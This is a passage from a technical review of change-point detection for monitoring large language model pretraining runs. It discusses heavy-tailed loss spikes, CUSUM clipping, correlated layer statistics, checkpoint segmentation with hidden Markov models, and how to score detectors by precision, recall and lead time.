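Heavy tails also cause false alarms. Normal noise would cross a threshold of five standard deviations 0.13 times in 450,000 steps, but the accepted trajectory of the largest K2-Horizon model has 154 spike episodes above that level. The largest spike, at about 950 standard deviations, would add 475 to the CUSUM total in one step, 22 times the alarm threshold, and the total would then take about 3,800 healthy steps to return to zero. Limiting every reading to between −3 and 3 before adding it prevents a single spike from triggering an alarm, because an alarm then requires at least 16 extreme readings. An engineer can also record only whether each reading is above the healthy median. If the readings are independent, the shape of the tails then doesn't matter, but the delay in detecting a half-standard-deviation shift in normal noise rises from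 172 to about 290 steps. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adapts the Bayesian method to handle outliers and several streams. Brief spikes still need a separate alarm, because these methods are designed to filter them out.

Planned changes in the schedule or data can look like faults. *K2-Horizon* reports that the largest model's loss averaged 0.65 over the last 100 steps of the first mid-training stage and 0.51 over the first 100 steps of the next, which used different data and longer sequences. Any good detector would report a change there. The job should therefore start a new baseline at every planned change and every restart. Suppressing the alarms altogether would be risky, though, because the fault in the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity run also began at a restart.

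Finally, statistics from neighbouring layers tend to move together. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms from separate detectors, but it makes them arrive in bursts, so simultaneous alarms from forty layers are weaker evidence than forty independent alarms would be. Correlation is a bigger problem for pooled statistics. If 100 streams have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the standard deviation of their sum is 5.5 times as large as it would be if they were independent. A threshold set at five standard deviations by assuming independence is then only 0.9 actual standard deviations, and the sum exceeds it on 18% of steps.

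Halme and Koivunen suggest whitening, which uses the covariance matrix of healthy readings to transform the streams into uncorrelated ones. For 5,000 streams, that matrix has about 12.5 million distinct entries, so estimating it requires a long period of healthy training. A simpler option is to subtract the average across layers from each layer's reading and monitor that average separately, so that a fault affecting the whole model can still be detected.

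### Tests on real training runs

There is little evidence on how these detectors perform on large pretraining logs, because researchers have mostly tested them on simulations and on data from other fields. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* comes closest to testing a live alarm. It measured the loss's curvature along the gradient, after Adam's rescaling, and compared it with the limit beyond which each update overshoots by more than the last. In a 10-million-parameter model, sustained periods above the limit matched all seven loss spikes. Requiring a sustained excess is a simple way to accumulate evidence, as CUSUM does. But seven spikes are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since a detector that catches 65% of spikes would catch all seven about 5% of the time.

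Other researchers have looked for change points in saved checkpoints after training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks the gap in perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each part of BLiMP, a grammar test. It divides each curve into segments by minimizing

Σ C(segment) + penalty

where C measures how poorly a segment fits a single distribution and the penalty discourages extra segments. A fast approximation, binary segmentation, repeatedly splits the curve where this reduces the total most. The first change point marks the checkpoint at which the model begins to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. This is useful for dating a skill, but it needs the later checkpoints, so it can't serve as a live alarm.

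Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, divided whole runs into phases with a hidden Markov model, as van der Wal and colleagues had done. Such a model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unseen states, each with its own typical readings, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. The fitting algorithm repeatedly estimates how likely each checkpoint is to belong to each state, then uses these estimates to update the states' typical readings and the transition probabilities.

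The readings at each checkpoint were 14 statistics of the weights, including norms, variances and average singular values, standardized so that large quantities did not dominate. Elgaar and Amiri fitted one model jointly to 14-million-parameter runs with four data orders: random, by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, and by the variety of verbs. They tried 1 to 20 states, and five scored best on two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. All four orders had the same map of transitions between states, though runs ordered by word frequency, for example, stayed longer in the second state.

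A hidden Markov model will cut even a smooth trend into consecutive pieces, so this result doesn't show that training has five distinct stages. The runs also shared a learning-rate schedule, which could have produced part of the common sequence. Repeating the analysis with a different schedule would help show how much the schedule contributed.

The shared map also did not show a difference of practical importance. In small models trained in random order, a few directions dominated the output matrix late in training, and the loss got worse. Models trained in the other three orders avoided this sharp concentration, yet all four groups went through the same sequence of states. The 14 statistics average over all matrices or weights, which may have hidden a change in just one matrix.

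### How to score a detector

Precision is the share of alarms followed by a real event, and recall is the share of events preceded by an alarm. A detector can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, in the larger of the image-and-text models discussed earlier, the RMS signal had a recall of about 90% but a precision of only about 18%.

Both numbers depend on the length of the window after an alarm in which an event still counts. With 154 events at random times in 450,000 steps, an alarm at a random step has a 7% chance of an event within the next 200 steps and a 50% chance within the next 2,000. A long window can therefore make a useless detector look good, so a detector's score should always appear next to the score for random alarms. Several alarms before the same event should count once. Replays of the same stretch of training after a rollback should also count once, because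 otherwise a single bad checkpoint could dominate the score.

Reports of lead time should include the distribution as well as the average, because a few very early alarms can raise the average even when many others come late. The time left to act is also shorter than the logged lead time. If an alarm comes 40 steps before the damage, but the job logs every 10 steps and takes another 6 to send the alert, as few as 24 steps may remain, or 4 minutes at 10 seconds per step.

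A detector's threshold should be set on some runs and its performance scored on others, because steps within one run are too closely related to provide an independent test. The released K2-Horizon logs are a promising place to start, with 977 spike episodes on the accepted trajectories of six models. However, those episodes are defined by the loss and most are brief, so they can't be used to measure how well a detector finds lasting changes.

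To test how quickly a detector catches lasting changes, an engineer can add an artificial shift of known size to a healthy stretch of a real log and measure how long the detector takes to flag it. Running the same detector on the unaltered log gives the false-alarm rate under real trends, correlations and outliers. Deliberately damaged runs paired with otherwise identical healthy runs, like those of Huang and colleagues, are a more realistic test, because a real fault may change many streams in ways that an artificial shift does not reproduce.
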